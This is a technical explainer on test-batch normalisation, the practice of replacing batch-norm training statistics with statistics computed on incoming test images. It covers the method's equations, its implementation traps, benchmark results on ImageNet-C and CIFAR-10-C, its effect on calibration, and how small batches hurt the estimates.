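# Test-time adaptation of batch-normalisation statistics under distribution shift

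## Batch normalisation and what a change in the images does to it

Many image classifiers contain batch-normalisation (BN) layers, which shift and rescale the numbers passing through the network. They use the training statistics, which are means and variances recorded on the training images. If the classifier receives images from a different camera, or images taken in fog, these statistics may no longer fit. Test-batch normalisation replaces them with means and variances computed on the incoming images. It needs no labels and leaves the learned weights unchanged.

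Test-batch normalisation's results range from large gains to complete failure, sometimes on the same network. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested it in *TTN* on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small images in ten classes, corrupted by noise, blur, weather and digital effects. The unadapted model, which uses its training statistics, misclassified 18.27% of the images. Test-batch normalisation lowered the error to 14.49% when images came in batches of 200, but when they came one at a time it raised the error to 90.00%, the same as random guessing among ten classes.

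Only the batch size differed between those last two figures. The method assumes that the batch is a fair sample of the new conditions, but the batch may be too small, or it may contain only trucks, in which case its mean reflects the trucks as much as the fog. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) listed three conditions that such methods may depend on, all of which real deployments easily break: the test images share one type of shift, they arrive in batches, and the classes are equally common.

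### What the layer computes

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across an image. Each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel, or feature map. Each number, called an activation, measures how strongly the filter's pattern, such as an edge or a patch of texture, appears at one position. Later layers apply filters to the channels of earlier layers.

BN works on one channel at a time. Suppose a batch holds n images and the channel's grid has H rows and W columns. The channel then has n × H × W activations in the batch. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, who introduced the layer, pool all of them, across images and across positions, so that every position in the grid gets the same treatment. Writing z for an activation:

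μ = (1 / nHW) · Σ z

σ² = (1 / nHW) · Σ (z − μ)²

y = γ · (z − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The first two lines give the channel's mean and variance, and the third gives the layer's output. The averages run over positions as well as images, so 32 images with a 10-by-10 grid supply 3,200 values for each mean.

The small constant ε prevents division by zero in a channel that hardly varies. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, give 10⁻³ as the usual default and 10⁻⁵ as common for some larger models. Along with its weights, the network learns two affine parameters for each channel, the scale γ and the offset β. If γ equals the standard deviation and β equals the mean, the layer returns its input unchanged (ignoring ε), so normalising does not limit what the network can represent. Test-batch normalisation keeps the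 trained values of γ and β.

### Training mode and prediction mode

During training, μ and σ² are computed from the current batch, which held 32 images in Ioffe and Szegedy's ImageNet runs. The output for one image therefore depends slightly on the other images in its batch. Ioffe and Szegedy found that this dependence helped guard against overfitting, but they considered it "neither necessary nor desirable" for prediction, because they wanted the output to depend on the input alone.

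So a trained network switches to fixed values. Ioffe and Szegedy average the batch means over many training batches, and average the batch variances with the usual m/(m − 1) correction for a sample of size m. Common practice is to keep running averages of both as training proceeds. With μ and σ² frozen, the layer reduces to one multiplication and one addition per channel:

y = a · z + b, where a = γ / √(σ² + ε) and b = β − a · μ

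No other test image enters this expression, so the prediction for an image does not depend on which others arrive with it or in what order. This matters particularly for single images, for which *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) calls batch statistics "ill-defined". In a layer with no spatial positions, the mean of a single example is its own value and the variance is zero, so the output is β whatever the example.

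Test-batch normalisation leaves the BN statistics in training mode while the rest of the network predicts as usual. Nado and colleagues describe it as a one-line code change. The prediction for an image is then no longer independent of the other images in its batch.

### How a changed image moves the activations

The simplest case is a change of contrast. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) considers a network trained on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits on black, and then given new samples with a lighter background and dimmer strokes. The pixel mean shifts and the variance shrinks. Multiplying every pixel by one number and adding another brings the new digits closer to the old ones.

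A BN layer can correct for a rescaling and shift of its activations if it recomputes its statistics on the changed images. If a change multiplies all of a channel's activations by a positive number and adds a constant, the mean and standard deviation change to match, so (z − μ)/σ stays the same, apart from the effect of ε. This doesn't happen if the statistics are frozen after training. Suppose a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, and a noisy sensor changes these to 5 and 2 (the numbers are invented). Normalised with the training statistics, the activations have mean 3 and standard deviation 2, but the next layer learned its weights on inputs with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Its outputs are then wrong too, and the error passes to later layers. Normalising with the new statistics, by subtracting 5 and dividing by 2, restores the mean to 0 and the standard deviation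 to 1.

Most real changes are more complex than a rescaling. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020) state in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* that renormalising removes the shift if the shift affects only the means and variances of the activations. Blur and snow change more than that, so renormalising only partly removes the shift they cause. Still, three sets of measurements suggest that a good deal of the change is in the means and variances.

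In 2020, Nado and colleagues recorded activations in a 20-layer network and found that corrupted images pushed them outside the range seen in training. Recomputing the statistics on the corrupted images brought the activations largely back into that range. The same year, Schneider and colleagues measured the distance between the training statistics and those of the corrupted images for each type of corruption. The unadapted model made more errors as this distance grew, and the relation was especially close within a family of corruptions, such as noises or blurs. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization For Practical Domain Adaptation* (2016), Li, Wang and colleagues took batches of 64 images from Caltech-256 and Bing image search, with the same classes in both. Using only the means and variances from a single layer, a linear classifier could identify the source of a batch almost perfectly.

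In practice, images change for ordinary reasons. Schneider and colleagues mention hospital scanners from different makers, dirt collecting on a factory camera, and a car driving into a sandstorm. Each disturbance lasts for many images, so the method has a batch to learn from.

### Covariate shift and label shift

The grey digits are an example of covariate shift, because greying a 7 changes the image but not its correct label. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images x changes between training and test, p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), but the correct label y for any given image stays the same, p_train(y|x) = p_test(y|x).

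Label shift is a change in how common the classes are, so p_train(y) ≠ p_test(y). Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, give an example with two classes whose activations centre on −2 and +2. The classes are equally frequent in training, so the overall mean is 0. If the first class makes up seven-eighths of the test images, the mean drops to −1.5, although the images within each class have not changed.

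The channel's mean shifts in both cases, and the cause can't be identified from the mean alone. Test-batch normalisation subtracts the mean either way, which is right for the grey digits but moves ordinary images towards the wrong side of the boundary in the two-class example.

### Corruption benchmarks and mCE

Most of the evidence on the method comes from corruption benchmarks, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich took its 50,000 validation images and applied 15 artificial corruptions at five severities each, 75 versions in all, to make ImageNet-C. The corruptions fall into four groups:

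| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption imitates something that happens to real pictures. Gaussian noise can appear in low light, and motion blur when the camera moves quickly. CIFAR-10-C applies the same corruptions to the smaller CIFAR-10 images. There are also four extra corruptions, one per group, which is why some papers count 19 types. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test networks on corruptions that were not in their training data.

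Some corruptions are much harder than others, and a plain average of error rates would let the hard ones dominate. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of AlexNet, an early deep network. With E(s, c) for the error rate at severity s of corruption c:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network that many later papers use as their reference, scored 76.7 in 2019. Its CE on individual corruptions ranged from 57 on brightness to 89 on frosted glass.

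Schneider and colleagues reported in 2020 an average accuracy of 39.2% for the mCE of 76.7, so about 61% of the answers were wrong, not 76.7%. A difference of one point between two papers may come from the set-up. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) notes that research groups have used slightly different processing pipelines for ImageNet-C, and Burns and Steinhardt reported in 2021 an accuracy of 38.1%, rather than 39.2%, for a ResNet-50 from the same public software library.

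The original benchmark scored each image on its own. In 2020, Schneider and colleagues proposed that models should also be allowed to use n unlabelled images together, with n = 8 for partial adaptation and n = 50,000 for full adaptation. Every batch in their scheme comes from a single corruption at a single severity. This assumption fits a factory camera with a dirty lens quite well, but it is optimistic for a service that receives photographs from thousands of different phones.

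### From a closing remark to prediction time

Ioffe and Szegedy did not design BN for any of this. They wanted faster training, and got it: in 2015 their best-tuned version of an ImageNet classifier needed 14 times fewer training steps to match the original's accuracy. The layer spread widely, and *Machine Learning* (2025) still describes it as popular, especially in computer vision, with its dependence on batch size as a drawback. (Some alternatives normalise within each single image, and so have no training statistics to replace.)

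Their explanation for the speed was "internal covariate shift". As the early layers learn, the inputs to the later layers keep changing, and BN was supposed to hold those inputs steady. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* by adding random noise after each BN layer, with a mean and variance that changed at every step. This made the inputs to later layers less steady than in a network without BN, yet training went almost as well as with ordinary BN. They proposed instead that BN smooths the loss landscape, the surface that training descends, so that larger steps are safe. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) proposed another explanation, that BN separates the length of a weight vector from its direction.

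The argument is not settled. In *Batch normalization does not improve initialization*, Dannemann and Junike (2025) used one neuron and three data points to construct a counterexample to a lemma by Santurkar and colleagues about starting weights. The counterexample does not affect the noise experiment, but Dannemann and Junike add that the mechanism of BN "is not yet fully understood".

Test-batch normalisation does not depend on resolving the dispute about why BN speeds up training. Internal covariate shift, as defined in 2015, arises because the weights change during training. At test time, the weights are frozen and the images change. Schneider and colleagues make the same distinction and take no position in the dispute.

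In the conclusion of the 2015 paper that introduced batch normalisation, Ioffe and Szegedy wondered whether a network might carry over to new data "with just a recomputation of the population means and variances". Li and colleagues tried this the following year and called it AdaBN. They hypothesised that a network's weights store knowledge about the labels, while its BN statistics store knowledge about the domain, the particular source of the images. They ran unlabelled images from the new domain through the network, computed each neuron's mean and variance over the whole set, and then used those statistics to classify the images. Average accuracy on a standard office-objects benchmark rose only from 75.5% to 76.7%. The gain was far larger for a cloud detector moved from one satellite's images to another's, where the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 38.95% to 64.50%.

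AdaBN is a domain adaptation method, and such methods usually start with a collection of target images. Some successors moved adaptation further from prediction time. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) describes one of them, AutoDIAL, a generalisation of AdaBN in which the target images also help to train the weights.

In 2020, two groups independently proposed recomputing the statistics on test images instead of relying only on those from training. Nado and colleagues, at Google, noted that large systems already group incoming requests into batches because the hardware runs faster that way. For a few milliseconds, each batch provides an unlabelled sample of current conditions without extra data collection, so they recomputed the statistics on each one. Schneider and colleagues, in Tübingen and Munich, started from robustness benchmarks and argued that scoring every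 image in isolation understates how well a deployed model could perform. They also proposed averaging the new statistics with the training statistics when few images are available. Both groups reported large improvements on ImageNet-C, with Schneider and colleagues reducing ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2.

Later work has more often built on this step than questioned it. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey of methods that keep adjusting a model while it runs, calls adjusting BN statistics the cornerstone of efficient adaptation, but warns that small batches make the estimates noisy. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) tried reverting to fixed training statistics within a more elaborate method, using batches of 64, and found that adapted statistics performed better overall.

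## Replacing the training statistics with those of the test batch

### One pass through the network

Test-batch normalisation needs a single forward pass. Suppose a network that alternates convolutions and BN layers receives a batch of 100 foggy photographs. The first convolution turns the photographs into channels of activations. The first BN layer normalises each channel with its mean and variance over the 100 photographs, then applies its trained γ and β. The second convolution works on the output, the next BN layer computes its own means and variances from the result, and so on up to the class scores.

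Each BN layer computes its test-batch statistics from activations that the earlier BN layers have already corrected. The means and variances for all the layers therefore can't be recorded in one pass through the unadapted model and installed together afterwards. Suppose two successive BN layers both had a standard deviation of 1 in training, and a new camera doubles the contrast, so the deviation at the first layer is now 2. The unadapted first layer still divides by 1 and passes on values twice as large as they should be, so the recorded deviation at the second layer is also 2. When both recorded values are installed, the first layer divides by 2, which corrects the scale, but the second layer also divides by 2, so its outputs are half the right size.

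If the whole batch fits in memory, one forward pass computes the BN statistics in the right order. Fifty thousand images do not fit, so to measure the statistics on ImageNet-C, Schneider and colleagues split the network into stages with a few BN layers each. They ran all the images through one stage, repeated this once for each BN layer in the stage while updating its statistics, and then fed the corrected outputs to the next stage.

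### Traps in the code

Schneider and colleagues published a few-line recipe for the software library PyTorch. It puts the whole network in evaluation mode (PyTorch's name for prediction mode), then puts only the BN layers back in training mode.

Switching the whole network to training mode, rather than only its batch-normalisation layers, also turns on dropout, which sets a random share of activations to zero. Burns and Steinhardt trained their CIFAR-10 network with a dropout rate of 0.3, so in training mode its dropout layers would discard 30% of their activations at random while classifying test images. The standard ResNet-50 contains no dropout, so the mistake can go unnoticed for a long time in code tested only on that network.

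In training mode, a BN layer normalises with the current batch's statistics, but by default it also mixes them into its stored statistics. This gradually overwrites the training statistics, which is easy to miss because predictions made in this mode don't use the stored values. PyTorch's default gives each new batch a weight of 0.1, so the training statistics make up 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the stored values after 10 batches and about 0.5% after 50. Anyone who then switches back to evaluation mode to score the unadapted model is scoring a different model. Blending test-batch statistics with the training statistics also goes wrong, because the stored values are no longer the training statistics. Saving a copy of the stored statistics before the first test batch and restoring it afterwards avoids both problems.

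The order of the images also matters when the statistics come from the test batch. Evaluation code usually leaves the test set unshuffled, because order makes no difference with fixed statistics. Schneider and colleagues tell users to shuffle. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class, so if the files are sorted by class, a batch of 50 can come entirely from one class, such as a single breed of dog.

Even when implemented correctly, recomputing the statistics can slightly reduce accuracy on clean images. In 2021, Burns and Steinhardt recomputed them on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.8%. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it fell from 63.8% to 60.3%. They traced the loss to data augmentation, the random alterations made to training images. They had padded the training images with zeros at the edges and randomly cropped them, but had not done this to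 the test images. The padding had contributed to the training means, so recomputing the statistics made an unneeded correction for its absence.

Computing the statistics on test images cropped in the same random way, and then classifying the plain images, returned accuracy to 94.8% and 64.0%. This also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 83.6% to 86.7%, but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%, so the method isn't a safe default.

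### The shift it undoes exactly

Recomputed statistics cancel a rescaling and shift of a channel's activations, and Burns and Steinhardt spelled out when the cancellation is exact. Let z be an activation that the network would have produced on an unshifted image, and z′ the activation it produces on the shifted one. The method removes the shift completely if, throughout a channel,

z′ = a · z + b

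with a positive, and with the same a and b for every image and every position in the grid. The channel's mean is then aμ + b and its standard deviation aσ, so a and b drop out (ignoring ε):

(z′ − (aμ + b)) / (aσ) = (az − aμ) / (aσ) = (z − μ) / σ

If a channel has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in training, the layer normalises an activation of 3 to +1, because 3 is one standard deviation above the mean. A shift with a = 0.5 and b = 3 changes the mean to 0.5 × 2 + 3 = 4, the standard deviation to 0.5, and the activation of 3 to 4.5.

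| Statistics used | Calculation | Normalised value |
|---|---|---|
| Training statistics, no shift | (3 − 2) / 1 | +1 |
| Training statistics, shifted image | (4.5 − 2) / 1 | +2.5 |
| Test-batch statistics, shifted image | (4.5 − 4) / 0.5 | +1 |

With the training statistics, a moderately strong response looks like a very strong one. The sign of a matters because a standard deviation is never negative, so a negative a flips the sign of the normalised output. With a = −0.5 and b = 3, the activation of 3 would become 1.5 and the mean would be 2, so the layer would output −1 instead of 1.

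A uniform change of brightness or contrast nearly meets the condition at the first layer. A filter takes a weighted sum of pixels, so if every pixel value changes from x to ax + b, the filter's output is multiplied by a and shifted by an amount that is the same everywhere except at the padded edges of the image. Once the first BN layer has removed the change, all later layers receive the same activations as they would from the original photographs.

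Burns and Steinhardt also explain why less tidy shifts might come close to this form. They treat a filter as a pattern detector, and imagine that green is associated with frogs and that every image becomes greener. A somewhat green image should then no longer count as evidence of a frog, but a very green one still should. Subtracting the new mean has this effect. Blur makes edges fainter, so an edge detector's outputs shrink towards zero. Dividing by the new, smaller standard deviation amplifies the remaining signal to the range the next layer was trained on.

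All images and positions must share the same a and b, which is the hardest requirement to meet. If fog covers only the upper half of each photograph, no single pair of values describes the change, and recomputing the statistics can make the model less accurate.

Even when the shift is the same everywhere, it may change the activations nonlinearly instead of only scaling them and adding a constant. In *Test Time Adaptation Using Adaptive Quantile Recalibration*, Mehrbod, Vianna and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified network with one hidden layer, in which the shift can be any strictly increasing function of each activation. They showed that matching the mean and variance recovers the original activations only if this function is a straight line. Their method matches 101 percentiles of each channel to those recorded on training images, and in the idealised model it recovers the original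 activations for any such function.

On real corruptions, percentile matching was modestly more accurate than test-batch normalisation. With a ResNet-50 and batches of 128 ImageNet-C images, it reached 53.9% accuracy against 52.7% at severity 3, and 33.7% against 32.5% at severity 5. Estimation error may have reduced the gain, since percentiles are harder to estimate than a mean, especially at the extremes. Still, percentile matching is a far more flexible channel-by-channel correction and gained only about one percentage point, so corrections of this kind probably cannot recover most of the remaining lost accuracy.

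### Correcting only part of the network

The channel in the worked example also shows why the mean and variance should be corrected together. Correcting both gives the right answer, (4.5 − 4) / 0.5 = +1. Correcting only the mean gives (4.5 − 4) / 1 = +0.5, and correcting only the variance gives (4.5 − 2) / 0.5 = +5, which is much further from the right answer than the unadapted model's +2.5.

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, tested replacing only the means or only the variances. On ImageNet-C, replacing both raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 39.2% to 48.7%, but replacing only the means lowered it to 37.2%, and replacing only the variances lowered it to 34.2%. On CIFAR-10-C, replacing both raised a 20-layer ResNet's accuracy from 68.2% to 73.0%, while replacing only the variances raised it to 79.3%. Benz and colleagues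 offer only a weak explanation for this difference, that CIFAR is the simpler dataset.

In 2020, Nado and colleagues found that a 20-layer ResNet did noticeably worse on CIFAR-10-C when they adapted only its last BN layer than when they adapted none. They used test-batch statistics in that layer and kept the training statistics in all the others. The last BN layer is the natural candidate for saving effort by adapting a single layer, since its output is closest to the class scores.

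Their explanation is that misalignment builds up from layer to layer, and that one rescaling at the end can't compensate for it. Between the BN layers the network mixes channels and cuts off negative values, so a uniform stretch in an early channel becomes a more complicated distortion by the end. They also trained a ResNet-20 with only one BN layer, placed just before the final linear layer, and adapting that layer kept most of the benefit of the full method. A late correction can work in a network trained with no other BN layers, but it failed in one whose earlier BN layers were still applying the wrong statistics.

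Benz and colleagues divided eight networks into thirds and adapted one third at a time on CIFAR-10-C. Adapting only the final third had little effect, changing accuracy by between −1.0 and +1.6 points. Adapting only the front third produced most of the gain in nearly every network. A ResNet-50 scored 74.0% unadapted, 83.7% with the front third adapted and 83.1% with all layers adapted. One would expect this if the corruption enters at the front, because once the early layers have undone it, the later layers receive roughly the same activations as in training and their training statistics fit again.

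The later layers may also need adapting. In the same experiment, adapting the front third of a 28-layer wide ResNet took it from 78.4% to only 82.1%, while adapting every layer took it to 86.8%. Schneider and colleagues measured how far each layer's statistics shifted in a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, using their stage-by-stage procedure to correct the earlier layers first. They found large shifts both near the input and in the final layers. They suggest that the early shifts reflect superficial changes, such as brightness or contrast, and the late ones something more abstract.

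### Whole set, fresh batch or frozen batch

The statistics need not come from the batch being classified. AdaBN and the full-adaptation test of Schneider and colleagues use the whole target set. This gives the most precise estimate, but the network cannot make predictions until all the images have arrived.

Computing new statistics for every batch works from the first batch and stores nothing, but the same image may get a different label depending on the other images in its batch. Nado and colleagues, who used this method, tested whether the statistics must come from the batch being classified or can come from any data with the same shift. For each corruption and severity, they froze the statistics of the first batch of 500 images and reused them for all later batches. Performance dropped only marginally on both CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C.

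The benefit thus comes mostly from measuring how the fog changes the activations, and any decent sample of foggy images is enough for that. Freezing the statistics makes each prediction independent of the other images again, but the statistics will be out of date when the fog lifts.

*Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview* (2026) uses a version of the frozen variant as its main test protocol. The network estimates its statistics on a preview of images from the new domain and keeps them fixed during evaluation. The paper argues that normalising with the evaluation batch is itself a form of adaptation to the test data, so the main protocol forbids it for every method compared. A second protocol allows it, as does most research on test-time adaptation. The choice of protocol matters when interpreting published scores, because the paper attributes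 most of the gain of test-time adaptation methods on networks with BN to the re-estimated statistics.

A compromise is to keep a running average of the statistics over the test images seen so far. Schneider and colleagues reported in 2020 that this came close to the result for the full dataset even when images arrived one at a time, and that a faster decay reduces the influence of old conditions. Among more elaborate adaptation methods, CoTTA takes its statistics from the current batch, while AdaContrast and RoTTA keep moving averages, according to *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*.

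| Variant | Images behind the statistics | What else affects a prediction | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole target set | All test images | Nothing, once the statistics are fixed | Needs all the images in advance |
| Each batch afresh | The current batch | The other images in the batch | A small or one-sided batch |
| Frozen batch | One early batch | Nothing, once the statistics are fixed | Goes stale when conditions change |
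| Running average | Recent test images | The images that came before | Someone has to choose the decay rate |

### The gains on corrupted images

In 2020, Schneider and colleagues took an ordinary ResNet-50 from a public library and replaced its training statistics with ones computed on all 50,000 ImageNet-C images for each combination of corruption and severity. This lowered its mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7 to 62.2 and raised its accuracy from 39.2% to 50.7%.

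The improvement was not specific to one network. In tests of all 25 pretrained architectures in the same public library, including small mobile networks, VGG networks and DenseNets, every family improved, typically by around 10 points of mCE. Each estimate used 2,000 images.

In a harder test, Schneider and colleagues examined whether adaptation could still improve networks already trained for robustness with AugMix and DeepAugment, using 4,096 images for each estimate of the statistics. AugMix trains on random mixtures of altered versions of each image. DeepAugment alters images by passing them through a distorted image-processing network.

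| Model | mCE, unadapted | mCE, adapted | Accuracy, unadapted | Accuracy, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.7 | 62.2 | 39.2% | 50.7% |
| ResNet-50, AugMix | 65.3 | 51.0 | 48.3% | 59.8% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 45.4 | 58.1% | 64.5% |
| ResNeXt-101, DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 38.0 | 65.2% | 70.3% |
| Assemble Net | 52.3 | 50.1 | 59.2% | 60.8% |

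An ordinary ResNet-50 using test-batch statistics classified more corrupted images correctly than an unadapted one trained with AugMix (50.7% against 48.3%). Adaptation improved the AugMix network as much as the ordinary one, so the benefits of the two methods add up. Assemble Net, which combines several published training tricks, had been the best unadapted ResNet-50 on the benchmark, but it gained little from adaptation, and the adapted AugMix network overtook it.

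The same year, Nado and colleagues recomputed the statistics on each test batch and reported an mCE of 60.28 for ResNet-50. They trained their own network and tested it on 19 corruption types, so the two-point improvement over 62.2 is not evidence that per-batch statistics work better than statistics from the whole test set.

Benz and colleagues used far fewer images. For each corruption and severity they drew one random batch of 32, computed the statistics, and classified the whole test set with them. ResNet-50 still gained 9.5 of the 11.5 points that Schneider and colleagues obtained with 50,000 images. The network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix rose from 58.1% to 63.3%. (How accuracy depends on the number of images, and what to do with fewer than 32, is a subject of its own.)

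To estimate how much further accuracy could improve, they also trained a 20-layer ResNet directly on images with each of several corruptions and treated its accuracy as a rough upper limit. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise at severity 3, the unadapted network scored 33.41%, the adapted one 62.26%, and the one trained on noisy images 87.55%. Replacing the statistics therefore closed a little over half of the gap between the unadapted network and the limit. On brightened images, the unadapted network scored 90.44%, already close to the limit of 91.59%, and adaptation lowered accuracy to 82.64%. Averaging accuracy over corruptions can hide such losses.

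In 2021, Burns and Steinhardt repeated the ImageNet-C test with the same public ResNet-50 and obtained a smaller gain in accuracy, from 38.1% to 46.9%. On TinyImageNet-C, accuracy rose from 24.7% to 40.1%.

The gain has persisted in recent work. In 2025, Mehrbod and colleagues used test-batch normalisation as a baseline for their percentile method. They ran a ResNet-50 on batches of 128, recomputed the statistics for each batch, and tested 19 corruption types with three random seeds.

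| Severity | Unadapted model | Test-batch normalisation | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.9% | 67.3% | 5.4 |
| 3 | 41.6% | 52.7% | 11.1 |
| 5 | 19.4% | 32.5% | 13.1 |

The gain grows with the severity of the corruption, which makes sense if there is more shift to remove. But at severity 5 the adapted network still misclassifies two in three images. At severity 3, accuracy rose for 18 of the 19 corruption types, with the largest gain for impulse noise (25.1% to 44.5%), and fell only for defocus blur (38.0% to 37.2%).

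All these figures come from a favourable set-up, in which each set of statistics is computed from one corruption at one severity, with the classes well mixed. Within that set-up, the evidence is about as strong as any in this field. It comes from several independent groups and covers many architectures, and the latest replication came five years after the first results. Researchers now use the method as a point of comparison. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) uses it on CIFAR-10-C, under the name BN-adapt, as the baseline that changes no learned parameters. *Tempora* (2026), which studies how useful adaptation is when predictions have a deadline, includes it as AdaBN among nine methods on ImageNet-C.

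### Calibration

A classifier outputs a probability with each answer, and users may want to act on that probability, for instance by sending doubtful scans to a doctor. A network is well calibrated if, when it gives an answer 80% probability, it is right about 80% of the time. Under distribution shift, networks tend to be overconfident.

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the N predictions into bins by their confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers:

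ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) · |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

Here |Bᵢ| is the number of predictions in bin i. If a network gives every answer 90% confidence and gets 70% right, its ECE is 20 percentage points.

In 2021, Burns and Steinhardt found that using the test batch's statistics lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 12.0 to 5.2 points on ImageNet-C, from 21.5 to 11.3 on CIFAR-10-C, and from 25.0 to 15.2 on TinyImageNet-C. On Stylized ImageNet, in which an algorithm has changed the textures of the photographs, ECE fell from 30.9 to 12.9.

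Nado and colleagues found the same tendency in 2020 and offered a partial explanation. A standard way to reduce overconfidence is temperature scaling, which divides the network's final scores by a constant, the temperature, so that the probabilities become less extreme. Practitioners choose this constant using labelled images, usually clean ones. The standard deviation in a BN layer acts as a similar divisor, but test-batch normalisation recomputes it for each batch without labels. In Nado and colleagues' comparison, temperature scaling with the training statistics did worse under shift than test-batch normalisation.

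Raising ε enlarges the divisor in every BN layer. This noticeably improved calibration in single networks, but accuracy collapsed once ε was more than about 100 times its default.

ECE can improve while predictions remain poor or get worse. In Burns and Steinhardt's test on Stylized ImageNet, the network became better calibrated, but its accuracy rose only from 7.1% to 10.2%. Nado and colleagues therefore also report the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, which penalises wrong answers as well as misplaced confidence. The two measures usually improved together on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-v2, a newly collected set of ordinary photographs in the ImageNet classes, test-batch normalisation lowered ECE from 8.5 to 6.5 points, but accuracy fell from 62.02% to 58.32% and the Brier score got about 6% worse. For ensembles of ten networks on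 ImageNet-C, accuracy and Brier score improved while ECE got worse, which Nado and colleagues suspect is an artefact of the number of bins.

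## Small batches: estimation error and blending with the training statistics

A mean computed from four images can be far from the mean of all images taken under the same conditions. Test-batch normalisation carries this estimation error into every BN layer, and the error grows as the batch shrinks. In 2023, Lim and colleagues measured the effect on 15 corruptions at severity 5. They used a 40-layer wide ResNet for CIFAR-10-C and its 100-class counterpart CIFAR-100-C, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet-C. The table gives the error rates.

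| Images per batch | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 18.27% | 46.75% | 93.34% |
| 200 | 14.49% | 39.25% | – |
| 64 | 15.02% | 40.21% | 74.24% |
| 16 | 17.10% | 44.03% | 76.81% |
| 4 | 26.28% | 59.10% | 85.74% |
| 2 | 35.65% | 80.65% | 95.35% |
| 1 | 90.00% | 99.04% | 99.86% |

On CIFAR-10-C, adapting with batches of 16 images still beats the unadapted model, but with batches of four the error is eight points higher than without adaptation. The break-even point depends on how badly the unadapted model does. Schneider and colleagues (2020) found that a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C needed batches of about 8 images to break even and 16 to 32 to get nearly the full gain. In *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2023), a 28-layer wide ResNet misclassified 43.50% of CIFAR-10-C images without adaptation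 and 38.57% when adapted with batches of two.

### Why a single image fails

With one image in the batch, each BN layer computes its mean and variance over that image's grid of activations. After normalisation, every channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 within the image, whatever the image shows.

Suppose a channel responds to fur. Its activations are high across a photograph of a dog and low across one of a truck. In a mixed batch, normalisation leaves the dog's activations mostly above zero and the truck's mostly below. If the layer normalises each photograph alone, each photograph's activations average zero, so the overall amount of fur is lost and only the pattern of higher and lower positions remains. Many networks average each channel over its grid just before computing the class scores, so they rely mainly on the overall level. Error rates for single images are close to those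 of random guessing on all three benchmarks.

Slightly larger batches suffer a milder form of the same loss, because each image contributes to the mean that the layer subtracts from it. If an image's channel average is m, and the other images in the batch average m′, then subtracting the batch mean leaves

(1 − 1/n) · (m − m′)

Each image contributes to the batch mean, so subtracting that mean removes part of the image's own deviation from the population mean. This part is half in a batch of two images and a sixteenth in a batch of 16. The batch's standard deviation also tends to be smaller in small batches, and dividing by it partly makes up for the loss, but each image is still normalised against only a few others.

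### The best blend for the mean

The test-batch statistics come from the right distribution but are estimated from a small sample. A weighted average of these and the training statistics, which come from a very large sample of the wrong distribution, can be closer to the test distribution's true statistics than either is alone.

Let μ_s be the training mean, μ_t the true mean under the new conditions, and δ = μ_t − μ_s the shift. The batch mean μ comes from n independent samples with standard deviation σ, so it is right on average and has variance σ²/n. The blend is

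μ̃ = α · μ + (1 − α) · μ_s

Its error has two parts. The share given to the training mean pulls the estimate away from the truth by (1 − α)δ, and the share given to the batch mean adds random error with variance α²σ²/n. The expected squared error is therefore

E(α) = (1 − α)² · δ² + α² · σ²/n

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best blending weight:

α* = δ² / (δ² + σ²/n) = n / (n + σ²/δ²)

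The last form matches the pseudo-count rule α = n/(N + n), with

N* = σ²/δ²

The best pseudo-count therefore depends on the size of the shift relative to the spread of the activations, not on the batch size. The larger the shift, the fewer samples the training statistics are worth.

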